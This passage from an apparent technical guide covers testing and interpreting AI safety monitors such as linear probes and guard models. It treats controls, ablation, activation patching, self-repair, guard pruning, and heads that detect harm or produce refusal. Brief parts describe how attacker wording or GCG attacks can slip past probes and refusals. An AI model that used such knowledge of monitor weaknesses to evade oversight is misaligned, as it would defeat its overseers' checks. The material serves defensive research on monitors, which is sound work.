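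The strictest way to group examples for testing is to hold out whole datasets. McKenzie and colleagues' probes scored above 0.99 on unseen examples of their synthetic data but averaged 0.916 on six datasets from other sources. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes this kind of transfer over performance on familiar data, because earlier truthfulness probes had failed on changes as simple as adding "not".

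Choosing the best layer is a form of training, so an engineer who picks the layer on the test set and reports its score there will overstate the probe's performance. Suppose all 80 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each measurement has a random error of about 0.01. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 80 measurements will be about 0.924 on average. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

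The engineer can avoid this problem by choosing the layer through cross-validation on the training data. In five-fold cross-validation, the engineer divides that data into five parts, trains on four, measures on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been held out once. The engineer then uses the test set only to measure the chosen probe. McKenzie and colleagues picked layer 31 this way. When they later repeated the sweep, accuracy peaked at layer 30 and declined slowly after it, so the exact layer matters little.

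*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows what happens when researchers make many comparisons without correcting for them. The title refers to neuroscientists who scanned a dead salmon and found "brain activity" related to human emotions. The paper describes a similar result in BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some of the many combinations of layer and activation pattern correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. With 240 comparisons, about 12 would do so by chance.

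### Word counts, random labels and untrained models

Even a correctly measured score can come from something trivial, and three controls test for this. The one that takes the least compute is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs. On McKenzie and colleagues' training data, one such classifier reached 88.9% accuracy, using words such as "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "whiskers" for low. Their probe did far better than a bag-of-words classifier on the outside datasets, so it had learned more than word counts. But it still used individual words. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but not after they deleted "emergency".

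A sweep of token averages comes close to including this control already. In models like Llama, the activation at layer 0 depends only on which token it is. If $n_v$ is the number of times token $v$ occurs in a prompt of $T$ tokens, and $e_v$ is its starting vector, a linear probe on the average gives

$$w\cdot\bar z = \sum_v \frac{n_v}{T}\,(w\cdot e_v),$$

plus a constant. This is a bag-of-words classifier with one weight per token. If the curve is already high at layer 0 and hardly rises afterwards, the test set does not require anything beyond vocabulary.

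Random labels test how much a probe can memorise. A linear probe on activations 4,096 numbers wide can usually fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples perfectly, so its training accuracy is nearly meaningless. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a stricter test that also works on held-out text. They studied probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

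A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, or 4.5 points. The network's real score is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because it could have memorised most of the answers. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers:

| Activations given to the linear probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
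|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes on the first layer are the most accurate, and probes on the second are hardly more accurate than probes on an untrained network. But word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe there has to get more of its accuracy from other information. Hewitt and Liang suggest that first-layer probes may be slightly more accurate because word identity is easier to recover there.

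Selectivity depends on both the probe and the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. Control accuracy therefore depends on how well the activations preserve word identity, as well as on how much the probe can memorise.

An engineer could adapt this control to harm probes by giving each topic a random label and including every topic in both the training and test data. A probe that predicts these labels well can memorise topics, so its harm score may reflect which topics were dangerous in training.

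Many papers instead draw a new random label for every example, which is a weaker test. *To See or To Please* (2026) did this with 1,000 examples for models that process images. Probes trained on random labels averaged about 48% and never exceeded 53% at any layer, while the real probes reached at least 99%. This is good evidence that no test examples had leaked into training. But no classifier of any size could beat chance on new examples with random labels, so the result does not show how much the probe can memorise. It also does not rule out a difference in format between the harmful and harmless prompts, since random labels are unrelated to format too. *Reasoning Theater* goes too far in concluding from a similar result that its attention probe reads out the answer without doing extra computation.

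The third control trains the same probe on a model with the same architecture but random weights. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes for truth at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained weights. With random weights, logistic regression scored 0.50 and the mean-difference probe 0.58, so the signal in that case came from training.

Probes on an untrained model often score well above 0.5 because random layers still pass on some information about which words are present. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three models for readable features and got scores of 0.60 to 0.68 from untrained versions, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 from the trained ones. If a harm probe scores 0.80 on the trained model and 0.65 on the untrained one, training accounts for 0.15 of its score. Sometimes training adds almost nothing. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*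 (2025), probes recovered the chemical properties of 32,054 molecules about equally well from a trained molecule-designing network and an untrained copy. Only the trained network could design useful molecules, so the probes did not detect what training had changed.

A probe that passes all three controls has found information that goes beyond word counts, that it could not easily have memorised, and that depends on the model's training. The information may still be about format or topic, and the model may never use it.

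### Available at a layer, or used by the monitor

Each point on a sweep's curve comes from a different, newly trained classifier, so the sweep does not show where an existing monitor gets its information. A new probe can succeed by using information that the deployed one does not use, like occupancy in the lock example. The curve also does not show where the information arose. If a head in layer 12 adds the fact that the house belongs to someone else, probes at layers 13 to 30 may all recover it, so a peak at layer 30 does not mean that the fact was computed there. Similarly, a guard's middle layers may contain a perfectly decodable label that its final verdict does not depend on.

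Some probes take in every layer and learn how much weight to give each one, and these weights do belong to the monitor itself. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, built such probes for models that are already serving users. Their "scoring attention" version first combines the tokens within each layer into a summary vector $v^{(\ell)}$, then combines the summaries:

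$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{\tanh(u\cdot v^{(\ell)})}}{\sum_k e^{\tanh(u\cdot v^{(k)})}}, \qquad v=\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, v^{(\ell)},$$

where $u$ is a learned vector. A linear classifier takes $v$ and gives the verdict. On ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 real user prompts, this probe reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 80.5 with Llama-3.2-3B. Plain pooling over tokens and layers reached 73.5, and a larger attention probe reached 84.5. The ranking was the same on two other models. Meyoyan and Del Corro attribute the gains mainly to the choice of tokens and layers, but the three probes have about 3,000, 100,000 and 35 million parameters, so some of the improvement may come from size.

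For toxic prompts, the layer weights were above average at layers 17 to 28. For correctly classified harmless prompts, they were highest at layers 27 and 28, with a smaller peak at layer 0. Misclassified prompts had weights typical of the class the probe wrongly assigned them to. The weights therefore vary with the probe's classification, but it is unclear whether they help determine it or merely depend on the same features of the prompt.

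Meyoyan and Del Corro conclude from the plot that no single layer dominates. Their formula guarantees this in advance. The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so no layer can have more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another. With 29 sets of activations, counting layer 0, the most that one can receive is

$$\frac{e}{e+28e^{-1}} \approx 0.21,$$

and the least is about 0.005. The weights would look spread out even if one layer contained all the useful information.

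A layer's weight also differs from its contribution to the verdict. If the final classifier has weights $c$, layer $\ell$ with weight $\alpha_\ell$ contributes $\alpha_\ell\,(c\cdot v^{(\ell)})$. A layer with a weight of 0.15 and a projection $c\cdot v^{(\ell)}$ of 0.2 adds only 0.03, while one with a weight of 0.05 and a projection of 10 adds 0.5. Because the residual stream accumulates, a large contribution from layer 28 may be information already present at layer 17. Only layer 0 is easy to interpret, because only word identity is available there.

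### Equal accuracy with different features

Probes trained on the same layer, token position and data can have similar accuracy but rely on different features. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found this in *Decodability is Not Causality* while preparing to compare a probe's features with those that drive the model's behaviour. They trained logistic regression on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False" when instructed to deceive. An appendix reports that when they varied the regularisation parameter $C$, accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed almost completely.

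They measured the change with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear on either list. The last column converts the index into a count.

| Regularisation | Overlap with the unregularised probe's top 30 | Features shared, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| $C = 1.0$ | 0.62 | 23 |
| $C = 0.1$ | 0.43 | 18 |
| $C = 0.01$ | 0.07 | 4 |

Probes that are equally accurate in testing can rely on different features whenever those features overlap in what they encode. Suppose two coordinates both respond to lock-picking vocabulary and are equal on every training prompt. Probes with weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) then give identical scores on those prompts. Regularisation favours (1, 1) because its squared length is 2 instead of 4, but all three have the same accuracy. If an attacker finds a wording that leaves the first coordinate at 3 and reduces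 the second to 0, the probes score 6, 3 and 0, and the third misses the attack completely.

Tiwari and colleagues dropped logistic regression from their main analysis for this reason. They instead used another group's truth direction, found by regressing the activations on whether a statement is true and whether it contains a negation. This method has no regularisation setting, so it gives one direction for a given dataset. That makes the analysis repeatable, but it doesn't make the direction correct, and different training statements could still change it.

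The phrase "the features this probe relies on" therefore has a definite meaning only for one probe with fixed weights, a fixed layer and a fixed rule for combining tokens. For a safety monitor, that should be the deployed probe. An analysis of a research copy with a different $C$ may not apply to the deployed probe, even if both catch the same share of test prompts. An engineer who retrains the deployed probe has to repeat the analysis on the new weights.

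## Removing components to see which ones the monitor needs

Ablation can show what an existing monitor depends on because it doesn't retrain the monitor, whereas a layer sweep trains new classifiers. An experimenter removes part of the guard or, for a probe, part of the watched model at or below the probe's layer, then runs the same text again and measures how much the monitor's score changes.

### Choosing the unit and the measurement

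An experimenter can remove a layer, an attention head, an MLP, a neuron, a direction, a sparse autoencoder feature or a node in an attribution graph, which is a diagram of how signals pass through the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with coarse units and moving to finer ones. To remove a layer, the experimenter passes its input directly to the next layer. *SoK* (2025), a review of causal methods for language model security, usually limits layer removal to runs of consecutive layers so that the model stays coherent.

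For a guard, the most informative measurement is usually the unsafe margin, the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe". For a probe, the equivalent is its raw score. Counting changed verdicts is cruder and can exaggerate a small effect. For example, removing a head can change the verdict by lowering the margin only from 0.1 to −0.1. Probabilities also distort the comparison, because the same change in margin can change the probability by very different amounts. If a guard can only answer "safe" or "unsafe", a head that adds 2 to the margin raises the probability of "unsafe" by 1.6 percentage points when the margin starts at −6, and by 46 points when it starts at −1.

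Measuring probabilities can also miss components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had found two heads that lower the score of the right name. In the altered prompts that Zhang and Nanda used for comparison, the right name had a probability of only 3%, so no head could lower it by more than three percentage points, and they missed one of the two heads. They found both when they measured the difference between the logits of the two names. In a guard, the equivalent would be a head that pushes towards "safe", so removing it would raise the margin.

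Margins are the best measure to use during the search. Once the search has produced a few candidates, the engineer should also measure recall at a fixed threshold, because the monitor's operator will notice the difference as a change in recall.

### Choosing what to put in the component's place

A network always needs some vector where the removed output used to be. Zero ablation supplies zeros. Mean ablation supplies the component's average output over a dataset, so for component $c$ with output $a^{(c)}$ its effect on the margin $m$ is

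$$\Delta_c(x) = m(x) - m\big(x \,\big|\, a^{(c)} \leftarrow \bar a^{(c)}\big), \qquad \bar a^{(c)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a^{(c)}(x_i).$$

Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another text. These choices can give very different answers. The mean-difference probe from the lock example has weights (3, 1, 0) and constant −10, so it gives the burglar's request at (4, 3, 2) a score of +5. Its training prompts, half of them harmful, average (2.5, 2.5, 2), and the question about one's own shed is at (4, 0, 2).

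| Replacement | Score with vocabulary replaced | Score with ownership replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −7.0 | +2.0 |
| Dataset mean | +0.5 | +4.5 |
| Value from the shed question | +5.0 | +2.0 |

Vocabulary matters most in the upper two rows and not at all in the last, because the burglar's request and the shed question use the same lock-picking words. Ownership seems nearly irrelevant under mean ablation, which moves that coordinate only from 3 to 2.5. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that every ablation removes some fraction of a signal and that zero and mean ablation leave this fraction to chance. For a component with value $a(x)$ on one prompt and $a(x')$ on its counterpart, a replacement value $v$ removes the fraction

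$$k = \frac{v - a(x)}{a(x') - a(x)}.$$

Relative to the shed question, mean ablation removes one-sixth of the ownership signal, (2.5 − 3)/(0 − 3), so its effect is 0.5 instead of 3. Zero ablation removes the whole signal, but only by coincidence, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. A head that adds nearly the same vector on every text can look essential under zero ablation because later layers have adapted to that vector, even if the vector carries no information about harm.

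To remove a direction $d$ and keep the rest of an activation, the experimenter subtracts the activation's projection onto it:

$$x' = x - (x\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d, \qquad \hat d = \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

Removing a direction $\hat d$ at the layer where a linear probe takes its input changes the probe's score by $-(x\cdot\hat d)(w\cdot\hat d)$. The change is large only if both the activation and the probe's weights have large components along $\hat d$. If the removed direction is the probe's own direction $w$, every text, harmful or harmless, gets a score of $b$, the probe's bias. This follows from the algebra, so it gives no evidence about the watched model. The engineer can learn about the model by measuring something else, such as whether it still refuses, or by removing the direction several layers earlier and checking whether later layers restore it.

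### Patching between two requests

Activation patching gives the experimenter more control over what changes. Zhang and Nanda describe it as three runs. The clean run processes a prompt with the property of interest, here the burglar's request, and stores the activations. The corrupted run processes a closely matched prompt without that property. The patched run processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation copied from the clean run. The normalised patching effect is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the copied activation restores:

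$$P_c = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A guard's margin might be +3 for the burglar's request and −2 for a harmless counterpart, a gap of 5. If copying one head's output from the burglar's run into the harmless one raises the harmless request's margin to −0.5, the effect is 1.5/5, or 30% of the gap.

Copying a component's activations from a harmful run into a harmless one tests whether that component is sufficient to raise the margin. Removing it from the harmful run, or overwriting it with its harmless activation, tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two tests can disagree. Suppose a monitor flags a request only if head A has detected lock-picking and head B has detected that the door belongs to someone else. The harmless prompt, about watering one's own plants, has neither property.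 Copying either head's harmful output into that run doesn't produce a flag, because the other's is still missing, but removing either head from the harmful run stops the flag. If instead either head is enough, copying in one produces a flag, but removing one from the harmful run doesn't stop it, because the other remains.

An engineer who runs only one of the tests can therefore miss every component in one of these arrangements. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to patching for non-experts, wrongly treats an unchanged output as proof that the relevant information lies elsewhere. In the guard that needs both heads, head A carries relevant information but can't produce a flag alone.

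A positive result can also mislead, because a late activation already contains the results of everything before it. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports that patching the residual stream at the final token in Shieldstral, a 26-layer guard, flipped at least 99% of verdicts at every layer from 20 onwards. The paper rightly concludes only that the verdict is available in those activations.

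Patching can only find components that respond to what differs between the two prompts. Replacing "my neighbours' back door" with "my own back door" changes only the owner, so the heads that register lock-picking will show no effect. To find those heads, the engineer needs another pair that keeps the owner and changes the act. The prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each activation has a counterpart at the same position. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) built 45 sets of short Python programs in which every edit kept the same number of tokens in all four models they tested.

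Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words, so they don't need a counterpart prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the words. In the sentences about John and Mary, the heads that copy the answer normally direct 58% of their attention to the right name. When the names were swapped, these heads behaved as usual, but with the names' roles reversed. Noise made them split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide the copying then recovered only about half of the original logit difference, whereas it recovered all of it after a swap. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. In a test of factual recall in a larger GPT-2, noise made the most important layers look two to five times as important as swapping did. For an engineer who has matched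 requests like those used to test wording, they are therefore a better choice than noise.

### Ruling out general damage

Removing almost any part of a network can lower a monitor's score somewhat, so the basic comparison for a chosen set of components is to remove random components of the same kind and number, preferably from similar layers, over many draws. If removing ten chosen heads lowers the margin by 1.5 and removing ten random ones lowers it by 1.4, the chosen heads hardly matter more than random ones. Some components also affect nearly every task. The first MLP in GPT-2 is one of these, and its effect on the output is strong, so a test on harmful requests alone would make it look like a harm detector.

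Random components may also write smaller vectors than the chosen ones, so a stricter control matches the size of the disturbance. If replacing a chosen component changes the residual stream by $\delta = \tilde a - a$, the experimenter adds a random vector of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ at the same layer and token, and compares the effects on the monitor's score. If the replacement moves the score no more than the random vector does, the result is no evidence that the component has a special role.

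The network must still produce valid output after a component is removed. A guard's margin can be calculated even when its most likely next token is neither "safe" nor "unsafe", so the experimenter has to check which token ranks first. Refusal rates need a similar check, since a damaged model may fail to refuse because it writes nonsense. Damage can also be mistaken for a real effect on the margin. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that anything that pushes a model towards equal scores for all answers shrinks the difference between two logits. For example, a guard's margin might shrink from +3 to +1 on harmful texts and from −3 to −1 on harmless ones. Someone who tested only the harmful texts might conclude that the guard had lost a harm detector. That explanation would be much more plausible if the harmless margin had stayed at −3. Still, the symmetrical change could also come from removing a component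 that supplies evidence in both directions.

Finally, the engineer should recalibrate the threshold after removing a component. Suppose a head adds 1.5 to the score of every text. Removing it lowers all scores by 1.5, so recall at the old threshold may fall sharply. Lowering the threshold by 1.5 restores the original recall and false-positive rate, because the texts are still ranked in the same order. Recall at the old threshold therefore shows how the removal affects the monitor as deployed. To find out whether the monitor has lost information about harm, the engineer should measure recall at a new threshold, set to give 1% false positives on a separate set of harmless texts.

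### Redundancy and self-repair

Removing components one at a time fails badly when two of them do the same job. Suppose a guard gives a harmful request a margin of 3.0. Removing head A leaves 2.8, removing head B leaves 2.7, and removing both leaves −1.0. The single removals have effects of 0.2 and 0.3, which suggest a joint effect of 0.5. The true joint effect is 4.0, and the verdict changes from "unsafe" to "safe". The difference is the interaction:

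$$\Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B = 4.0 - 0.2 - 0.3 = 3.5.$$

Removing both heads and then restoring one at a time reveals this redundancy. Restoring A alone raises the margin from −1.0 to 2.7, which recovers 92.5% of the loss, and restoring B alone raises it to 2.8, or 95%. Either head is nearly sufficient on its own, so the monitor doesn't need both. Because removing just one has little effect, an engineer who tested only single removals might have concluded that both were useless and deleted them.

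Testing every pair is seldom practical, since a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs. Removing groups takes much less computation. The engineer can remove several neighbouring layers at once, or add one head after another to the removed set, and watch for a sudden drop. Zhang and Nanda found such interactions when they patched groups of neighbouring MLP layers. The largest joint effect was typically at least 20% above the largest sum of single-layer effects, and in one test with five-layer groups it was 1.75 times as large. Their results also show a limitation of grouping, since a joint effect belongs to the whole group and can't be credited to its middle layer.

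The engineer can check a finished list of components by corrupting everything that is not on it. If the monitor still works, the list is sufficient, though it may not be the shortest possible. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a list can seem better than it is if it leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer. When those components are corrupted, a list with only half of the helpful heads may match or exceed the full margin.

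Networks can also compensate for a removal with components that contributed little before. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described this in *The Hydra Effect*, which studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. For each attention layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the logit of the model's top answer, then replaced that output with the layer's outputs on 15 other prompts. In their illustrative cases, after they replaced the output of a layer such as 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Several late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. As a result, removing a layer often reduced the logit by less than the layer had directly added. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, later components compensated for about 70% of the loss, so removing a component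 that directly added 1.0 to the logit would reduce it by only about 0.3.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe such backup components as jumping into action when others fail. Ahmad and colleagues dispute this. They worked with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal behind the verdict. They weakened that signal in steps and measured the contribution $E$ of individual components further on. Most followed a straight line,

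$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 halfway to its value for the opposite statement, and −1 when it has that opposite value. With $E_0 = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1.5$, a component contributes −1.0 in normal operation, +0.5 at the halfway point and +2.0 after a full swap. It opposed the verdict all along, and ablation merely released the opposition.

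Of the 81 downstream components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these components, but weaker evidence that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, they used one kind of task apart from a check on GPT-2, and the straight line held only between the two natural values of the signal. Whichever account is right, an engineer can learn more by removing a signal in two or three steps than by deleting it once.

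Self-repair can also distort the comparison between a monitor and the model. Suppose a head in layer 12 supplies evidence of harm both to a probe at layer 15 and to a refusal that forms at layer 30. If the head is removed, three layers can compensate before the probe takes its input, and eighteen can do so before the refusal forms. The probe's score may therefore fall while the model still refuses, which makes the head seem to matter only to the monitor even though the model normally uses it too. To reduce this error, the experimenter can hold the later components at their original outputs while removing the head, or use path patching, which lets a change in one component reach only one chosen target.

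### Pruning a guard

No published study appears to have removed individual heads, neurons or layers from a current guard, or from a production monitor such as Anthropic's, and measured the effect on its verdicts. The nearest evidence comes from developers who removed parts of a network to make a guard smaller. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, describe how Meta produced a guard that fits on a phone. They started from Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model with 16 layers, and ranked its layers by the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output,

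$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_{\text{in}}\cdot x_{\text{out}}}{\lVert x_{\text{in}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{out}}\rVert}\right].$$

A similarity near 1 means that the layer hardly changes the direction of the residual stream, so it is a good candidate for removal. (The paper's text mistakenly states the reverse.) The researchers ranked MLP neurons by their average squared activation. After cutting the model to 12 layers and narrowing its MLPs, they trained it as a guard, partly by having it imitate a larger Llama Guard. They also stored most of its weights in 4 bits each and kept only the 20 output tokens that a guard needs. They compared the result with the full-size Llama Guard 3-1B, which came from the same starting model.

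| | Llama Guard 3-1B | Compressed version |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 12 |
| Neurons per MLP | 8,192 | 6,400 |
| Possible output tokens | about 128,000 | 20 |
| Size | 2.8 GB | 0.4 GB |
| English: F1, false positives | 0.899, 9.0% | 0.904, 8.4% |
| French: F1, false positives | 0.939, 1.2% | 0.873, 7.2% |
| German: F1, false positives | 0.851, 6.0% | 0.847, 13.5% |
| Portuguese: F1, false positives | 0.798, 10.8% | 0.844, 11.2% |

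In English, the compressed guard did as well as the full-size one. Its F1 was equal or higher in four of the eight other languages, although the paper reports five. But false positives rose sixfold in French and more than doubled in German, and testing only in English would have missed both increases.

These results show that a good English guard does not need 16 layers. They don't show that Llama Guard 3-1B makes no use of the four layers Meta cut, because Meta removed them before safety training, so the remaining layers could learn to do without them. The rankings also measured how much a layer or neuron changes or activates, and a small change can still decide a verdict. Since pruning, 4-bit storage and imitation of the larger guard all affect the final scores, the table doesn't show the effect of pruning alone. Meta later built the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 from a pruned version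 of Llama 4 Scout, according to *ReasoningShield* (2025).

### Heads that detect harm and heads that produce refusal

Researchers have done much more ablation on the models that monitors watch. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, tried to separate the heads that detect harm in a request from the heads that produce the refusal. They used 51 pairs of prompts that differ in very few words, such as a request for instructions to make a bomb and one for instructions to make a model. For each head, they measured how much more attention the final token paid to the changed words in the harmful version:

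$$D_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big(A_h(x_{\text{harmful}})_t - A_h(x_{\text{neutral}})_t\big)\right],$$

where $T$ is the set of changed positions and $A_h(x)_t$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from the final token to position $t$. They called the heads with the highest scores detection heads.

To find refusal heads, they let the model answer both prompts and subtracted the average activation during the neutral answer from the average during the harmful one, which gave a refusal direction for each layer. Refusal heads are those whose output extends furthest along their layer's direction while the model answers harmful prompts. Chu and colleagues selected "safety neurons" in the MLPs by the same measure. The detection heads were mostly in the early and middle layers, and the refusal heads were in later layers.

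A head might attend strongly to the word "bomb" because it is rarer or more surprising than "model", rather than because it signals danger. Chu and colleagues therefore measured how strongly the detection heads wrote along the refusal direction for other kinds of prompt. In Qwen3, this averaged 0.276 for harmful prompts, 0.082 for harmless prompts designed to look harmful, and 0.019 for mathematics problems. The other two models they checked showed a similar gap, so the heads were not simply responding to difficulty or alarming wording.

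They then set the outputs of detection heads to zero, up to 5% of all heads, and measured how much the refusal heads still wrote along the refusal direction. This refusal signal fell sharply in all six models. Removing the same number of random heads barely changed it, on average over ten draws. Removing safety neurons lowered it further, but this doesn't show that the neurons matter more, because 3% of neurons and 5% of heads aren't comparable amounts.

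Chu and colleagues also patched the detection heads' outputs in both directions between harmful and neutral prompts. The second and third columns below give the share of the gap in refusal signal that each patch accounted for. In a separate test, they removed the highest-ranked components of all three types and attacked the models with GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens that defeats refusal. The last column gives the share of answers that a Llama Guard model judged safe.

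| Model | Neutral output copied into harmful run | Harmful output copied into neutral run | Safe answers with 0%, 1% and 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.7% | 18.2% | 75%, 2%, 2% |
| LLaMA2 | 30.3% | 65.5% | 54%, 40%, 16% |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% | 51%, 14%, 0% |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% | 3%, 9%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% | 29%, 7%, 0% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% | 55%, 19%, 9% |

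Chu and colleagues point out that patching changes only the detection heads' output, so a resulting change in the refusal heads can't come from an earlier cause that both share. In five models, the detection heads influence the refusal heads. But in every model, adding their harmful output had more effect than removing it. Redundancy produces this pattern, so other components probably also carry evidence of harm to the refusal heads. In LLaMA3, the chosen detection heads were almost unnecessary.

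The falls in the last column are large but harder to interpret, because that test had no random control. It also removed the refusal heads, so it can't show what detection alone contributes. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that general disturbance to the model could matter a lot. Doubling the output of the top 3% of detection and refusal heads raised LLaMA3's share of safe answers under attack from 72% to 99%, but quadrupling it lowered the share to 8%. Since strengthening these heads too much can also make a model unsafe, a collapse after removing them doesn't prove that the model's safety depended on them.

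After Chu and colleagues permanently strengthened the components, Mistral refused 48.3% of borderline harmless prompts, up from 31.6%. Refusals of these prompts also rose in four of the other models and fell only in LLaMA2. They call these changes marginal, but part of the gain in safety evidently came from the models refusing more often in general.

The study did not include a monitor, but its method could easily be extended to one. A probe placed after the detection heads and before the refusal heads can depend on the detection heads but not the refusal heads. An engineer could copy the detection heads' outputs between matched prompts and record both the probe's score and the refusal signal to measure how much each depends on those heads. It would also help to know how the detection heads respond to jailbreaks. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) distinguishes heads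 that successful attacks suppress from heads that remain robust. A probe that depends on the robust heads is more likely to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

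## Tracing a probe's score back through the model

Ablation needs a new run of the model for every component it tests. With a linear probe, an engineer can also calculate from a single run how much each component adds to the score, because the residual stream is a sum. For a probe at layer $L$ and token $j$,

$$s_j = w\cdot x_j^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h w\cdot a_j^{(\ell,h)} + w\cdot m_j^{(\ell)}\Big) + b.$$

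Each term is one component's output projected onto the probe's weights. Suppose a tiny model has two heads and one MLP below the probe. On the burglar's request, the token's starting vector (its embedding) contributes 0.1, head A 1.4, head B −0.2, the MLP 0.9 and the probe's constant −1.0:

$$0.1 + 1.4 - 0.2 + 0.9 - 1.0 = 1.2.$$

Head A has the largest term, but it may not detect harm. If it also adds 1.3 to the score of the harmless question about watering plants, only 0.1 of its contribution helps to separate the harmful request from the harmless one. An engineer should therefore subtract the terms for a matched harmless request from those for the harmful request, which also cancels the constant.

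The split extends to most deployed probes. If a probe averages its scores over tokens, the engineer averages the terms too. For an attention probe, the split works once the token weights are treated as fixed. A probe on every layer needs more care, because a head's output in layer $\ell$ stays in the residual stream at all later layers. If the probe has weights $w_k$ for layer $k$, the head's total direct contribution is $\big(\sum_{k\ge\ell} w_k\big)\cdot a^{(\ell,h)}$, so the outputs of earlier heads are counted at more layers.

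A head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so the score also splits by source token. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) uses both splits on probes that identify how two things are related, such as "crosses" for a bridge and a river. Its HeadScore adds up each head's terms in favour of the predicted relation over its competitors, and its TokenScore does the same for each source token. When a probe correctly predicted "crosses", the high-scoring tokens included "crosses" but also "bridge", which merely tends to occur with that relation.

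To see how often such cues misled the probes, the researchers compared the TokenScores with how characteristic each word was of the predicted relation. Across four models, only 5.3% to 7.7% of the errors closely fitted a vocabulary shortcut. But nearly half of the positive evidence fell on characteristic words, and a probe can also rely on vocabulary when it is right. A high score for a token also doesn't mean that the word alone was responsible, because the vector at "lock", for example, already contains information from "pick".

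### Effects the direct split leaves out

The direct split counts only what a component writes straight into the probe's input. Suppose the MLP in the example responds partly to head A's output, and would contribute 0.3 instead of 0.9 if head A were removed. Based on the direct split alone, removing head A would lower the score by 1.4, to −0.2. The score would actually fall by 2.0, to −0.8, because the MLP's term would shrink too. A component with a direct term of zero can still be essential if later components turn its output into something that affects the score.

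Normalisation causes a different error. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention and MLP block, usually by dividing it by its root-mean-square size, and some probes take their input after this step. Suppose the size is 2, so the terms before division were 0.2, 2.8, −0.4 and 1.8. Without head A's 2.8, they add up to 1.6. Dividing by 2 and subtracting the constant gives −0.2, as before. But if removing the head also reduces the size of the stream to 1.6, the remaining terms add up to 1.0 after division and the score is 0.0, even if the MLP's output stays the same. The direct terms are exact for the run that produced them, but they can't be used to predict the score after a component is removed.

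### Transcoders and attribution graphs

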